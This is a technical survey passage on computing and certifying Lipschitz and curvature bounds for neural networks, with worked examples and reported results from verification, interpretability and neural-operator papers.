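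Kuang and colleagues (2026) argue for going back to the norm product and changing the network so that the product is tight. They mainly want to remove biases, which can make neurons cancel in a way that bounds computed from the weights alone cannot take into account. With a sine activation, for instance, sin(x) + sin(x + π) is zero everywhere, but the norm product is 2. Their quadrature network has no biases in its hidden layers. Each hidden value x yields both cos x and sin x, and the next layer combines them as A cos x + B sin x. Any shifted sine can be written in this form. For the cancelling pair, A = B = 0, so the norm of the weights is also zero. The activation also preserves the length of small changes, because the squares of its slopes, −sin x and cos x, add up to 1. The two outputs are therefore never both flat, whereas a ReLU neuron is flat whenever it is off. A trainable scale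 for each neuron plays the role of the rescaling matrix Λ.

Training minimises the loss plus μ times the product K. Every 200 steps in the classification experiment, it multiplies μ by K/L*, where L* is the target constant, so μ grows when K is above the target and shrinks when K is below it. A comparison on MNIST tested the quadrature network against four architectures with a guaranteed constant, including Sandwich and Almost-Orthogonal Layers, at ten targets between 10 and 100. The quadrature network had the lowest training loss at seven of them. At the three tightest targets, up to 16.7, a residual design called Convex Potential Layers did better.

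An ordinary ReLU network, trained with the same penalty but without the new activation, had 7.5 times the training loss of Sandwich at a target of 10. At targets of 59.9 and above, its loss was slightly lower than Sandwich's. Penalising the product was therefore enough to match a network built around LipSDP when the target was loose.

The practical benefit is harder to judge. Test accuracy was between 98.05 and 98.79 per cent for every method at every target, despite large relative differences in training loss. Neither accuracy nor loss measures how many inputs can be certified. The penalty also does not strictly enforce the target. At L* = 77.43, the final quadrature network had a product of 77.60, so its certificate has to use the larger number.

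## Enclosing the Jacobian over a region of inputs

The bounds in the previous section let every neuron have any slope between 0 and 1. Over a small region of inputs, many neurons have a narrower range of slopes. For example, a ReLU neuron may be off at every input in the region, so its slope there is always 0. A certifier that proves such facts can use them to enclose the Jacobian over the region, which means computing a set of matrices that contains J(x) for every x in the region. If the region is convex, the largest norm in that set is a local Lipschitz constant by the mean value inequality.

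### From a box of inputs to a constant

The simplest enclosures use interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with an interval that contains it. Adding two intervals adds their lower ends and their upper ends. Multiplying an interval by a negative weight also swaps its ends. Gründler, Maibaum and Petersen (2026), in *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks*, write out the algorithm for any depth. It starts from a box X, which gives each input coordinate its own interval, and bounds the value that reaches every neuron. For the three-layer network, these bounds are

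Z₁ = W₁X + b₁ and Z₂ = W₂σ(Z₁) + b₂.

The algorithm then converts each neuron's interval into an interval of slopes. For ReLU, the slope is 0 if the upper end is at most 0, and 1 if the lower end is at least 0. Otherwise the neuron is undecided and its slope interval is [0, 1]. For tanh, the slope is largest at 0 and falls on both sides, so the interval follows from the two ends and from whether 0 lies between them. With the slope intervals on the diagonals of S₁ and S₂, the product

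W₃ S₂ W₂ S₁ W₁

is an interval matrix that contains every Jacobian on the box. Gründler and colleagues state their Jacobian results for differentiable activations. For ReLU, the interval [0, 1] also covers the generalised Jacobian at the kinks, so the bound remains valid.

The last step is to bound the norm of the interval matrix. Gründler and colleagues measure inputs and outputs in the maximum norm, so the bound is the largest row sum after replacing each interval with its largest absolute value. In the Euclidean norm, a certifier can make the same replacement and take the spectral norm of the result, but discarding the signs can loosen the bound. For example, the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) has spectral norm 1.414, but the matrix of its absolute values has norm 2. A certifier can instead add the norm of the matrix of midpoints to the norm of the matrix of half-widths, which gives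 1.414 in this example because the half-widths are zero. Both bounds are valid, so a certifier can compute both and keep the smaller.

The region has to be a box, while a Euclidean certificate concerns a ball. A constant that holds on the box also holds on the ball of radius r inside it, but for an image of 784 pixels the box's corners are 28r from the centre. The constant therefore has to hold for many inputs outside the ball, which the certificate doesn't cover.

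### A network worked by hand

Take a network with two inputs, first-layer weights with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), ReLU, output weights (1, 1) and no biases. It computes

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂).

Both weight matrices have norm √2, so the product of norms gives a global constant of 2.

Let x₁ lie in [0, 0.4] and x₂ in [0.6, 1]. The first neuron receives x₁ − x₂, which is between 0 − 1 = −1 and 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so it is off. The second receives x₁ + x₂, which is between 0.6 and 1.4, so it is on. The Jacobian is therefore exactly (1, 1) everywhere on the box, and the local constant is √2, about 1.414.

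Now let x₁ lie in [0.5, 1.5] and x₂ in [0, 1]. The second neuron receives between 0.5 and 2.5 and is on. The first receives between −0.5 and 1.5 and is undecided. If s is its slope, the Jacobian is

(1 + s, 1 − s).

Interval arithmetic replaces s with [0, 1] and obtains the row ([1, 2], [0, 1]). The largest Euclidean norm in this set is √5, about 2.236, at (2, 1). But the network's Jacobian is (1, 1) where the first neuron is off and (2, 0) where it is on, so the true constant is 2. The local bound is also larger than the global bound from the product of norms, so a certifier that has both should use the product here.

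Regional bounds can also use biases, which the bounds in the previous section ignore. Kuang and colleagues' example sums d ReLU neurons with alternating signs, and no bound computed from the weights alone can be below d/2. On an interval where every neuron is on, all the slopes are 1 and the interval bound is 0, which is exact. If all the neurons have the same bias, they share a kink, and on an interval that contains it every slope is undecided and the bound returns to d/2.

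### The loss of dependency

The row (2, 1) combines a first entry computed with s = 1 and a second entry computed with s = 0. The network has only one slope s, but interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of it as a separate unknown. It also loses dependencies when bounding the neurons' inputs, so it may treat two values that always rise together as free to move in opposite directions. In a deep network the intervals widen from layer to layer, more neurons become undecided and the bound on the Jacobian grows.

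The usual fix is to split the box, bound the Jacobian on each piece and take the largest resulting constant. This constant is valid for the whole box because a straight line between two inputs passes through the pieces in turn, and the total change in output is the sum of the changes within the pieces.

At a kink, the bound depends on how the region is split. In the example, the first neuron switches on along the diagonal x₁ = x₂. Halving the intervals of x₁ and x₂ leaves some boxes that the diagonal crosses. The neuron can be on or off within each of those boxes, however small, so the bound remains 2.236. Splitting along the diagonal instead gives a constant of 1.414 on the side where s is 0 and 2 on the side where s is 1. The bound is the larger of these, 2, which is the true value.

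For smooth activations, halving the intervals is enough, because the slope varies little over a small box. An example is the two-neuron network f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5 from the previous section. Its steepest slope is 0.934, and LipSDP gives a bound of 1. On the interval from −2 to 2, each neuron's slope lies between 0.0099 and 1, so enclosing their difference gives a bound of 0.990. Splitting the interval into equal pieces improves this bound.

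| Width of each piece | Largest bound over the pieces |
|---|---|
| 4 (no splitting) | 0.990 |
| 0.5 | 0.973 |
| 0.25 | 0.957 |
| 0.125 | 0.945 |

Gründler and colleagues prove a general result that explains these figures. If the slope intervals narrow at a guaranteed rate as the box shrinks, the enclosure of the Jacobian does too. ReLU doesn't satisfy this condition because its slope jumps from 0 to 1.

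For ReLU networks, Gründler and colleagues give another test, which avoids interval arithmetic. They compute the activation pattern at every corner of the box. If all the corners have the same pattern, so does the whole box, because the inputs that share a pattern form a convex set. The network is then affine on the box, so its Jacobian is constant there, and computing it at any one point gives it exactly for the whole box. A box in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners, so the test is practical only when n is small.

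### Tighter enclosures without splitting

RecurJac, published by Huan Zhang and colleagues in 2019, bounds each entry of the Jacobian and, as Gründler and colleagues describe it, refines the bounds recursively. The refinement uses the signs of quantities already bounded. Suppose an entry is s₁y₁ − s₂y₂, where the slopes s₁ and s₂ lie in [0, 1] and [0.5, 1] respectively. Suppose also that y₁ = 2 + t and y₂ = 1 + t, where t is the slope of a neuron in an earlier layer and lies in [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic puts y₁ in [2, 3] and y₂ in [1, 2], which gives the entry an upper bound of 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. This bound uses t = 1 for y₁ and t = 0 for y₂.

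Since y₁ and y₂ are both positive, the entry is largest when s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 0.5. With those values substituted, it becomes

(2 + t) − 0.5(1 + t) = 1.5 + 0.5t.

Now t occurs only once and the bound is 2, which is exact. In a deeper network, we can repeat the same step one layer further back. The step requires known signs, so it helps less when many of the intermediate intervals contain zero.

Another way to organise the calculation is to use dual numbers, which carry a value together with its derivative and update both at every operation. ReLU maps the pair (u, u′) to (ReLU(u), s · u′), where s is the slope of ReLU at u. If both parts are sets instead of numbers, one pass through the network encloses the outputs and a column of the Jacobian. Laurel and colleagues (2022) built on this idea to enclose the generalised Jacobian, so their method also covers kinks. Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022)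 say in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* that this method improves on the earlier one of Jordan and Dimakis.

The kind of set determines how much dependency survives. A zonotope is a set of the form c + α₁g₁ + … + αₖgₖ, in which c and the g are fixed vectors and each α ranges over [−1, 1]. Since α₁ multiplies a whole vector, it ties the coordinates together. In the worked example, all the possible Jacobians lie in the zonotope

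(1.5, 0.5) + α(0.5, −0.5).

Its ends are (2, 0) and (1, 1), so the largest norm is 2, and the bound is exact without any splitting.

### Linear relaxation of the derivative

Linear relaxation keeps dependency by bounding each quantity with linear functions of the inputs instead of constants. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how the verifier α,β-CROWN does this. It represents a function F as a graph of elementary operations, such as additions and activations. It bounds each operation from above and below by linear functions and combines them into a bound for the whole graph:

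F(x) ≥ aᵀx + b for all x in the box.

The minimum of the right-hand side over a box is easy to compute, because each input takes its lowest value if its coefficient in a is positive and its highest value if the coefficient is negative.

Linear relaxation can decide neurons that interval arithmetic leaves undecided. Let t lie in [−1, 1], and let a second-layer neuron receive ReLU(t) − ReLU(t + 1) + 1. Since t + 1 is never negative, this equals ReLU(t) − t. Interval arithmetic bounds the two ReLU terms separately and obtains [−1, 2], so the neuron is undecided. A linear relaxation bounds ReLU(t) below by αt, which is valid for any α between 0 and 1. With α = 1, the neuron's input is at least t − t = 0, so the neuron is always on. With α = 0, the lower bound is −1 and the neuron stays undecided. The verifier therefore optimises these slopes, and the α in its name refers to them.

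The Jacobian is itself the output of a graph, since the chain rule consists of multiplications and additions. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* applies linear relaxation to that graph. Its difficult operation is the product of a slope s and a partial Jacobian entry y, both of which vary over the region. If s lies in [0, 1] and y in [l, u], then s(u − y) and (1 − s)(y − l) are never negative. Rearranging gives two linear upper bounds,

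s · y ≤ u · s and s · y ≤ y − l(1 − s),

and two lower bounds follow in the same way.

The worked example shows the benefit most clearly when the input is measured in the maximum norm. The constant is then the largest value of |1 + s| + |1 − s|. Interval arithmetic bounds the two terms separately by 2 and 1 and obtains 3. Neither 1 + s nor 1 − s is negative, so a method that keeps s as a variable can add them to get (1 + s) + (1 − s) = 2, the true constant.

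Bounds on derivatives also matter in control engineering. Li and colleagues write that α,β-CROWN can handle continuous-time systems, whose stability conditions contain Jacobians. A typical condition requires an energy-like function of the system's state to decrease over time, and the function's rate of change involves its gradient.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound is a method for choosing which piece of the region to split. To bound a Lipschitz constant, it keeps an upper bound on the Jacobian norm over each piece, and the largest norm found at any single point, which is a lower bound on the true constant. A piece whose upper bound is no larger than this lower bound cannot contain a steeper slope than the one already found, so the algorithm discards it. It then splits the piece with the largest upper bound, and repeats until that upper bound is close enough to the lower bound. If it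 runs out of time, the largest remaining upper bound is still a valid Lipschitz constant.

Li and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. Dividing every coordinate of an image is still impractical, because halving each of n inputs once produces 2ⁿ boxes, or 1,024 for ten inputs. An alternative is to split on an undecided ReLU neuron, so that it is off in one branch and on in the other. The diagonal cut in the worked example is a split of this kind, and *LipBaB* uses such splits to compute exact constants. The number of branches can still double with each undecided neuron, so tight initial bounds save a lot of computation by leaving fewer neurons undecided.

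Zhou and colleagues prove that their algorithm can approximate the local Lipschitz constant to any accuracy. The proof covers differentiable networks and ReLU networks in general position, a condition that almost all choices of weights and biases satisfy. The worked example is in general position, but enclosing each gradient entry in its own interval would leave the bound at 2.236, so intervals alone would not be enough to reach that accuracy. Their framework also includes enclosures by general convex sets, which can capture how the gradient entries vary together.

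They describe existing methods as either scalable or validated, and place their own among the validated methods that don't scale. Its main use is to provide reference values for checking faster methods. The implementation rounds outward so that floating-point errors cannot make the result too small. A later section covers this technique.

### The exact method and why it can't always be fast

*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* leaves the search to a mixed-integer solver, a general program for optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. The method, LipMIP, expresses both the network and the chain rule as linear constraints. Each neuron has a variable a, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. If the neuron's input u lies between l < 0 and h > 0, the constraints

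l(1 − a) ≤ u ≤ h · a

force u to be nonnegative when a = 1 and at most 0 when a = 0. At u = 0 both values are allowed. The slopes between 0 and 1 can be left out, because a norm over a convex set reaches its maximum at an extreme point.

The chain rule multiplies a by a partial Jacobian entry y. If y lies between m and M, the product p = a · y satisfies

m · a ≤ p ≤ M · a and y − M(1 − a) ≤ p ≤ y − m(1 − a).

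These constraints force p = y when a = 1 and p = 0 when a = 0. The numbers l, h, m and M come from a preliminary pass that propagates bounds through the network, so the exact method also uses the enclosures described above. The solver then maximises the norm of the Jacobian. When inputs are measured in the 1-norm or the maximum norm, all the constraints are linear and the optimum is the exact local constant of a single-output network in general position.

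The solver may need exponential time, but it maintains a valid upper bound throughout, so it can be stopped early. Letting each a take any value from 0 to 1 turns the problem into a linear program, which is much faster to solve and also gives an upper bound. In the worked example with the maximum norm, the linear program gives the exact constant of 2. On larger networks its bound is usually looser, as in the comparison in the first section.

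The paper's hardness theorem, from the first section, shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor of order d^(1 − c) for networks of size d, for any constant c > 0. The theorem assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that no algorithm solves a basic logic problem called 3SAT in less than exponential time. The proof relates the problem to finding the largest set of points in a graph with no two of them connected, which is one of the hardest problems to approximate.

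All the polynomial-time methods in this section, including interval enclosures, linear relaxation without branching and the linear program above, must be very inaccurate on some networks. More computing power or better engineering doesn't change that unless the running time becomes exponential.

The theorem still allows valid bounds with no guaranteed accuracy, which are all a sound certifier needs. It doesn't cover the Euclidean norm, for which the paper cites only an earlier proof that exact computation is NP-hard. Its hard networks need not be in general position, and it doesn't show that the networks people train are among them. The accuracy of a fast method on practical networks therefore has to be measured, for example against exact values on small networks.

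### Certified norms of whole functions

A Lipschitz constant describes the steepest point of a region, but some applications need an average over the region. Gründler and colleagues study networks that approximate solutions of differential equations. Such a network's error depends on how far it fails to satisfy the equation, integrated over the whole domain. Researchers usually evaluate this failure at sample points, which can miss a narrow spike between them, as with the sampled gradients in the first section.

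Interval arithmetic gives upper and lower bounds on integrals of the network's values and of its first and second derivatives. On each box K of inputs, it encloses the function to be integrated between a lower and an upper bound. The integral over K must then lie between these two bounds multiplied by the volume of K. The difference between the two products is the uncertainty on K, and the sum of these differences over all boxes is the total uncertainty.

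At each step, AdaQuad selects the boxes with the largest uncertainties until they account for a share θ of the total, and splits them. If each split reduces a box's uncertainty to at most a fraction r of its previous value, one step multiplies the total by at most 1 − θ(1 − r). When θ and r are both one half, the total uncertainty falls by at least a quarter per step.

The Jacobian enclosure bounds the network's first derivatives. Its norm is a local Lipschitz constant, which determines how finely to split a box to achieve the chosen r when integrating the network's values.

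Gründler and colleagues experimented on small networks with one or two inputs. In one experiment, they trained 100 tanh networks with three hidden layers of 32 neurons and 100 with one hidden layer of 200 neurons to fit a narrow peak. The relative gap between the upper and lower bounds shrank geometrically for both designs, but it started about ten times as large for the deep networks. They also bounded the interior error of a network trained to solve a two-dimensional differential equation with a steep wave front. The algorithm placed its smallest boxes where the error was concentrated.

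For integrals that include derivatives, they halved each marked box along every axis instead of using the refinement rule from their convergence theorem. That rule needs a Lipschitz constant for the enclosure, and the available estimates were often so high that the rule would have created too many boxes. The bounds are valid under either rule, but the theorem doesn't guarantee the geometric rate they observed with halving. The experiments don't show how the method performs with more inputs, where each halving produces many more boxes.

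### From one input to its neighbourhood

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs. Much of this work studies attention heads in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. For each token (a word or part of a word), a head assigns the tokens in the text weights that add up to 1. A researcher may observe that a head gives most weight to an earlier copy of the same name and conclude that it detects duplicates. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask whether such an observation still holds when the input changes slightly.

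They let every coordinate of every token's embedding, the vector that represents the token inside the model, change by up to ε. They mainly test whether the same token keeps the largest attention weight under all such changes. In the first layer of BERT-tiny, a small language model, the difference between two attention scores is a quadratic polynomial in the changes, scaled to variables α between −1 and 1. Bounding each term separately gives a certificate. For example, −2 + α₁ − 0.5α₁² + 0.4α₁α₂ is at most −2 + 1 + 0 + 0.4 = −0.6, so a competitor with this score difference always scores below the leading token. In GPT-2, an older language model with 124 million parameters, a normalisation step comes before the scores, and its nonlinear part adds a term to the bound.

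The method distinguished two heads in GPT-2's first layer that earlier research had classified as duplicate detectors. On 60 prompts with a repeated name, one head showed the expected attention in all 60 and the other in 36. At ε = 0.0005, Zhang and colleagues certified the first head on every prompt and the second on only 1.7 per cent. At 0.001 the rates were 95 per cent and 0, and at 0.002 both were 0. A missing certificate doesn't prove that the attention changes, because the bound may be too loose. However, in a broader test of GPT-2's first layer at ε = 0.001, the method certified 70.2 per cent of cases and 72.7 per cent survived an attack, so loose bounds accounted for few of the failures to certify.

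These neighbourhoods are small. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest replacement token, so the certificates do not cover changing a word in the prompt.

For later layers, Zhang and colleagues compute the Jacobian only at the original input. They use its largest columns as the vectors of a zonotope, then add a remainder to cover the dropped columns and the changes in the Jacobian over the neighbourhood. Linearising once kept the set from growing at every layer. In GPT-2's second layer, at ε = 0.001, they report a certified rate of 47.9 per cent, compared with 26.9 per cent for interval arithmetic and zero when they propagated their sets layer by layer. An attack left 78.1 per cent of the cases unchanged.

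A proof would need an upper bound on how much the Jacobian changes over the whole neighbourhood, which an enclosure could provide. Zhang and colleagues instead sample the Jacobian at 30 nearby points and multiply the largest change by 1.5 or 2. This estimate can be below the true maximum change, so it doesn't prove a bound. They argue that the results are still sound because a closed-form bound from the layers' Lipschitz constants is always available and always larger, but the existence of a larger valid bound doesn't make the estimate valid. The closed-form bound was too loose to use. At ε = 0.005, it was 124.7 for the deepest layer of a four-layer test model, about 2,000 times the sampled estimate of 0.061.

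Their results show that the estimate can be too low. With a factor of 1.5, two certified GPT-2 predictions changed under attack, and they then raised the factor to 2 for that model. They found no further counterexamples in 450 tests on GPT-2 and BERT-tiny, but they had chosen the factor using cases from the same set. The four-layer model used the factor of 1.5. In its last layer, they certified 85 per cent of 40 queries at ε = 0.005, but only 80 per cent survived the attack, so at least two of the certificates must have been false.

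## What the linear part leaves out

A certifier can also compute the Jacobian J(x) at a single input x and bound the remainder, which is the difference between the actual change in the network's output under a perturbation δ and the linear prediction J(x)δ. Zhang and colleagues only estimated this remainder for GPT-2, but a bound on how fast the Jacobian changes gives a proven limit on it.

### The remainder bound

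Suppose the Jacobian has a Lipschitz constant M, so that

‖J(y) − J(x)‖ ≤ M · ‖y − x‖.

On the straight path from x to x + δ, the output moves at time t with velocity J(x + tδ)δ, as in the proof of the mean value inequality, whereas the linearised response assumes the velocity J(x)δ throughout. The two differ by at most M · t‖δ‖ · ‖δ‖. The average of t over the path is one half, so

‖f(x + δ) − f(x) − J(x)δ‖ ≤ (M/2) · ‖δ‖².

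If g is the norm of J(x), an input change of length r moves the output by at most gr + (M/2)r². Setting this equal to the largest allowed change c gives the certified radius

r = (√(g² + 2Mc) − g) / M.

With g = 2, M = 10 and c = 0.5, the linear term alone gives a radius of 0.5 / 2 = 0.25, but at that distance the remainder can add 5 × 0.25², or about 0.31. The formula gives a radius of (√14 − 2) / 10, or about 0.174. No certifier that uses only g and M can guarantee a larger radius, because the function 2t + 5t² has this slope at 0 and this curvature, and it changes by 0.5 at t ≈ 0.174.

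The proof compares J(x) with the Jacobian at points between x and x + δ. If M holds only on a ball around x, the certificate is valid only inside that ball. In *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024) use the fact that one of the two points is always x. A Lipschitz constant that covers only such pairs, which they call anchored, can be much smaller than the ordinary one. For tanh itself, lines from the point on the graph at 2 to any other point on it have slopes below 0.582, while the global constant is 1.

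Leaving out the linear term is also an error. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) examines a published formula for how far a classifier's internal features can move before its loss rises by a given amount. The formula omits the gradient. For an allowed rise of 0.0001, it gives a radius of 0.0299, but moving the features by 0.01 raised the loss by 0.00232, 23 times the allowed amount.

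### Bounding M layer by layer

The Jacobian of a composition f(g(x)) is the product of the Jacobian of f at g(x) and the Jacobian of g at x. When x moves, both factors change. Write L for the Lipschitz constants of the two functions and M for those of their Jacobians. The change in the second factor contributes at most L_f · M_g per unit of distance. The first factor changes by at most M_f times the distance that g(x) moves, which brings in one L_g, and multiplying by the Jacobian of g brings in another. Entesari and colleagues therefore obtain

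M ≤ L_f · M_g + M_f · L_g²,

and apply the rule to one layer after another. An affine map has M = 0. For a layer σ(Wx + b), a valid M is the product of three numbers: the largest second derivative of σ (0.770 for tanh), the length of the longest row of W, and ‖W‖. The first two limit how fast any neuron's slope can change, and the third comes from the multiplication by W in the Jacobian.

The curvature bound can grow faster with depth than the product of norms. If every layer has Lipschitz constant 2 and curvature constant 1, eight layers give a Lipschitz bound of 256 and a curvature bound of 32,640. If every layer has Lipschitz constant 1, the curvature bound is only the sum of the layers' curvature constants, which is 8 in this example. Entesari and colleagues recommend such layers for this reason.

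ReLU has no finite M, because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point. The one-neuron network in the first section illustrates the problem, with slope 0 at the input of interest and 100 a short distance away. But an activation can have a finite M without having a second derivative everywhere. ELU, which returns z for positive inputs and e^z − 1 for negative ones, has no second derivative at 0, but its slope changes gradually, with Lipschitz constant 1.

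Replacing ReLU with a smooth approximation makes M finite, but a close approximation makes M large. Softplus, log(1 + e^(βz)) / β, approaches ReLU as β grows, and its largest second derivative is β/4.

### When curvature helps

Let L be a Lipschitz constant over the region. The bound gr + (M/2)r² is at most Lr exactly when

r ≤ 2(L − g) / M.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) state in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* that curvature helps when the network's slope at x is much smaller than its Lipschitz constant, M is moderate and the radius is small. In the example with g = 2 and M = 10, a Lipschitz bound certifies a larger radius only if L is below about 2.87.

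Entesari and Fazlyab also add the next term of the Taylor series. They compute the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, at x and bound how fast it changes. If that bound is K, the remainder is at most (K/6)r³. For a single output such as the margin, the allowed fall is then

gr + (λ/2)r² + (K/6)r³,

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the negated margin, or 0 if that eigenvalue is negative.

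The two-neuron tanh network from earlier sections, f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5, shows that none of these bounds is always best. We treat f as a margin. LipSDP gives L = 1, the composition rule gives M = 1.54, and a similar calculation gives K = 4. The following table shows the certified radii at two inputs.

| Information used | Radius at x = 0 | Radius at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant | 1.02 | 0.46 |
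| Gradient and M | 1.15 | 0.38 |
| Gradient, Hessian and K | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| True radius | 1.53 | 0.53 |

At x = 0 the slope is zero, so the linear term adds nothing to the bound, and the bound with M is the tightest. At x = 1 the slope is already 0.93 in absolute value, so the Lipschitz constant of 1 is only slightly too high, and adding a remainder makes the bound worse. Using the Hessian helps at x = 1 but not at x = 0, where the cubic term is too large at this radius. All three bounds are valid, so Entesari and Fazlyab compute all of them and keep the tightest.

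### Results on trained classifiers

Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, introduced curvature bounds for deep networks. Instead of the closed formula for r, they search for the nearest point x′ at which the margin m is zero. That problem is hard because m is not convex. They therefore minimise

½‖x′ − x‖² + η · m(x′)

for a fixed number η. The first term has curvature 1 in every direction. If η is small enough, the curvature of m cannot outweigh it, so the sum is convex and its minimum is easy to find. The minimum is a lower bound on half the squared distance to the boundary, and the method chooses the η that gives the largest bound. If the minimising point lies exactly on the boundary, it is the nearest adversarial input and the certificate is exact. This happened for 44 per cent of MNIST images on a two-layer network trained for low curvature,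 and for 20 per cent on a four-layer one.

Singla and Feizi compared their certificate with CROWN, an earlier form of the linear relaxation used in α,β-CROWN. The table gives mean certified radii on MNIST for sigmoid networks.

| Layers | Ordinary training, curvature | Ordinary training, CROWN | Low-curvature training, curvature | Low-curvature training, CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.485 | 0.284 | 0.847 | 0.325 |
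| 3 | 0.069 | 0.246 | 1.078 | 0.398 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.195 | 1.053 | 0.406 |

On ordinary networks, the curvature certificate becomes almost useless by the fourth layer, because the bound on M includes the same products of norms that make Lipschitz bounds loose. Adding the bound on M to the training loss reversed this result and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The certified radii cover only a change to the runner-up class, and another class may have a smaller radius. Computing the curvature bound locally raised the mean radius from 0.50 to 0.58 on an ordinary two-layer network, but a simple local version did not significantly improve it on deeper ones.

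On the harder CIFAR-10 images, *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* reports a similar benefit from training. A network with six fully connected layers, trained with a penalty on M, classified 62.1 per cent of the images correctly. Its certified accuracy was 52.1 per cent at radius 0.141 and 29.2 per cent at radius 0.424. CRM, a training method based on Lipschitz constants, reached 42.7 and 12.6 per cent at those radii on the same architecture. With ordinary training, the network classified 61.9 per cent of the images correctly but had no certified images at either radius. The comparison is between complete training methods, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the certificate.

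The remainder bound can also prove that a prediction is not robust. Moving a distance r against the gradient lowers the margin by at least gr − (M/2)r². If this reduction exceeds the margin, some input within distance r has a different class, so no attack is needed to find one. On another CIFAR-10 network, Entesari and colleagues certified 47.16 per cent of the images as correctly classified and robust at radius 0.141. Their proofs of non-robustness showed that the true figure was at most 49.74 per cent. An ordinary attack had already given a lower limit of 48.46 per cent, so the proofs saved computation but did not narrow the range.

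### One linear response for a neural operator

A neural operator is a network that maps one function to another, for example a distribution of electric charge to the potential it produces. In *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators*, Hsiang, George and Anandkumar (2026) certify how much the output function can change when the input function changes by at most ε at every point. Checking only grid points is not enough. In their example, a change to the input that is zero at all eight grid points and positive between them shifts the output by 0.1 everywhere.

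Their method first propagates the unperturbed input a₀ through the network and encloses every neuron's value on each small cell of the domain. For each cell it then fixes one slope D and splits the effect of a change e in the neuron's input z:

σ(z + e) − σ(z) = De + r(z, e).

The terms De are linear, and the layers between activations are affine, so these terms compose into one linear map T from the input change h to the output. The method bounds each r over every change e that can occur and carries it through the later layers as an interval. The result is

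G(a₀ + h) = G(a₀) + Th + R(h),

where G is the operator and R(h) collects all the remainders.

The linear map gives a much tighter bound than interval propagation because it keeps signs. Suppose a change e reaches the output along two paths, with weights 1 and −0.9. Interval propagation treats the two effects as independent and bounds the output change by 1.9|e|. The composed linear map adds the weights first, so the bound is 0.1|e| plus whatever the remainders contribute.

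The activation doesn't have to be smooth, because D is a chosen number and the method bounds r directly. A ReLU neuron that stays on has D = 1 and no remainder. If the neuron may switch, D = ½ leaves a remainder of up to |e|/2, which shrinks in proportion to |e| rather than its square.

Hsiang and colleagues tested the linear map with values on a cell enclosed either by a constant interval or by a pair of bilinear surfaces fitted to the cell's four corners. The next table gives the largest width of the certified output range for two-layer operators on two equations.

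| Cell enclosure | Linear map | Poisson equation | Burgers equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | No | 0.128 | 5.01 |
| Constant | Yes | 0.0873 | 3.75 |
| Bilinear | No | 0.0401 | 4.29 |
| Bilinear | Yes | 0.000465 | 0.0247 |

Keeping the linear term narrowed the range by a factor of 86 for the Poisson equation and 174 for Burgers with bilinear cells, but by less than a third with constant cells. The linear map describes only the effect of h, so it cannot reduce the uncertainty about G(a₀), which remains large with constant cells. The best ranges are 7.5 and 4.9 times as wide as those found by sampling, so they are too wide by at most about those factors if the samples came close to the extremes. With bilinear cells, computing the linear map raised the running time from 0.8 to 2.9 seconds for Poisson and from 9 to 64 seconds for Burgers.

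The remainders still pass through every later layer as intervals, and Hsiang and colleagues write that the looseness grows exponentially with depth. They therefore don't certify robustness for the largest network they study, an eight-layer weather model with 572.5 million parameters. Instead, they keep its input fixed and bound the highest temperature it forecasts for California.

### Why attention has no global constant

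All the bounds so far need a finite limit on some derivative, and dot-product attention has no such limit over all inputs. The softmax function turns the scores between tokens into attention weights, and the output is the weighted average of the tokens' values. The tokens therefore determine both the weights and the values being averaged.

Consider three tokens that are single numbers, x₁ = 0, x₂ = R and x₃ = −R, with all the layer's weights equal to 1. The score between tokens 1 and j is x₁xⱼ. At x₁ = 0 all scores are zero, so each token has weight 1/3 and the first token's output is 0. If x₁ increases slightly, the weight moves from −R towards R at a rate proportional to R, and each unit of weight moved changes the output by an amount proportional to R. The derivative of the first output with respect to x₁ is

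1/3 + 2R²/3.

It equals 1 for R = 1, 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100. With R = 10, moving x₁ from 0 to 0.01 changes the output by about 0.67.

A certificate can restrict the inputs to a bounded set, on which the constant is finite. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) reviews such local bounds, which grow with the length of the text and the size of the inputs. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that the restriction matters little in practice because a model's possible inputs are finite in number and therefore bounded. The constant is then finite but, as the example shows, may still be too large to certify anything.

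The local constant also depends on how a head distributes its attention. The Jacobian of the softmax is diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the vector of attention weights. It is zero if one token has all the weight and has norm ½ if two tokens share it equally. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, use such facts to derive a tighter local bound and a training penalty that lowers it. A certificate's bound has to cover every distribution of weights that can occur in the region, not only the one at the original input.

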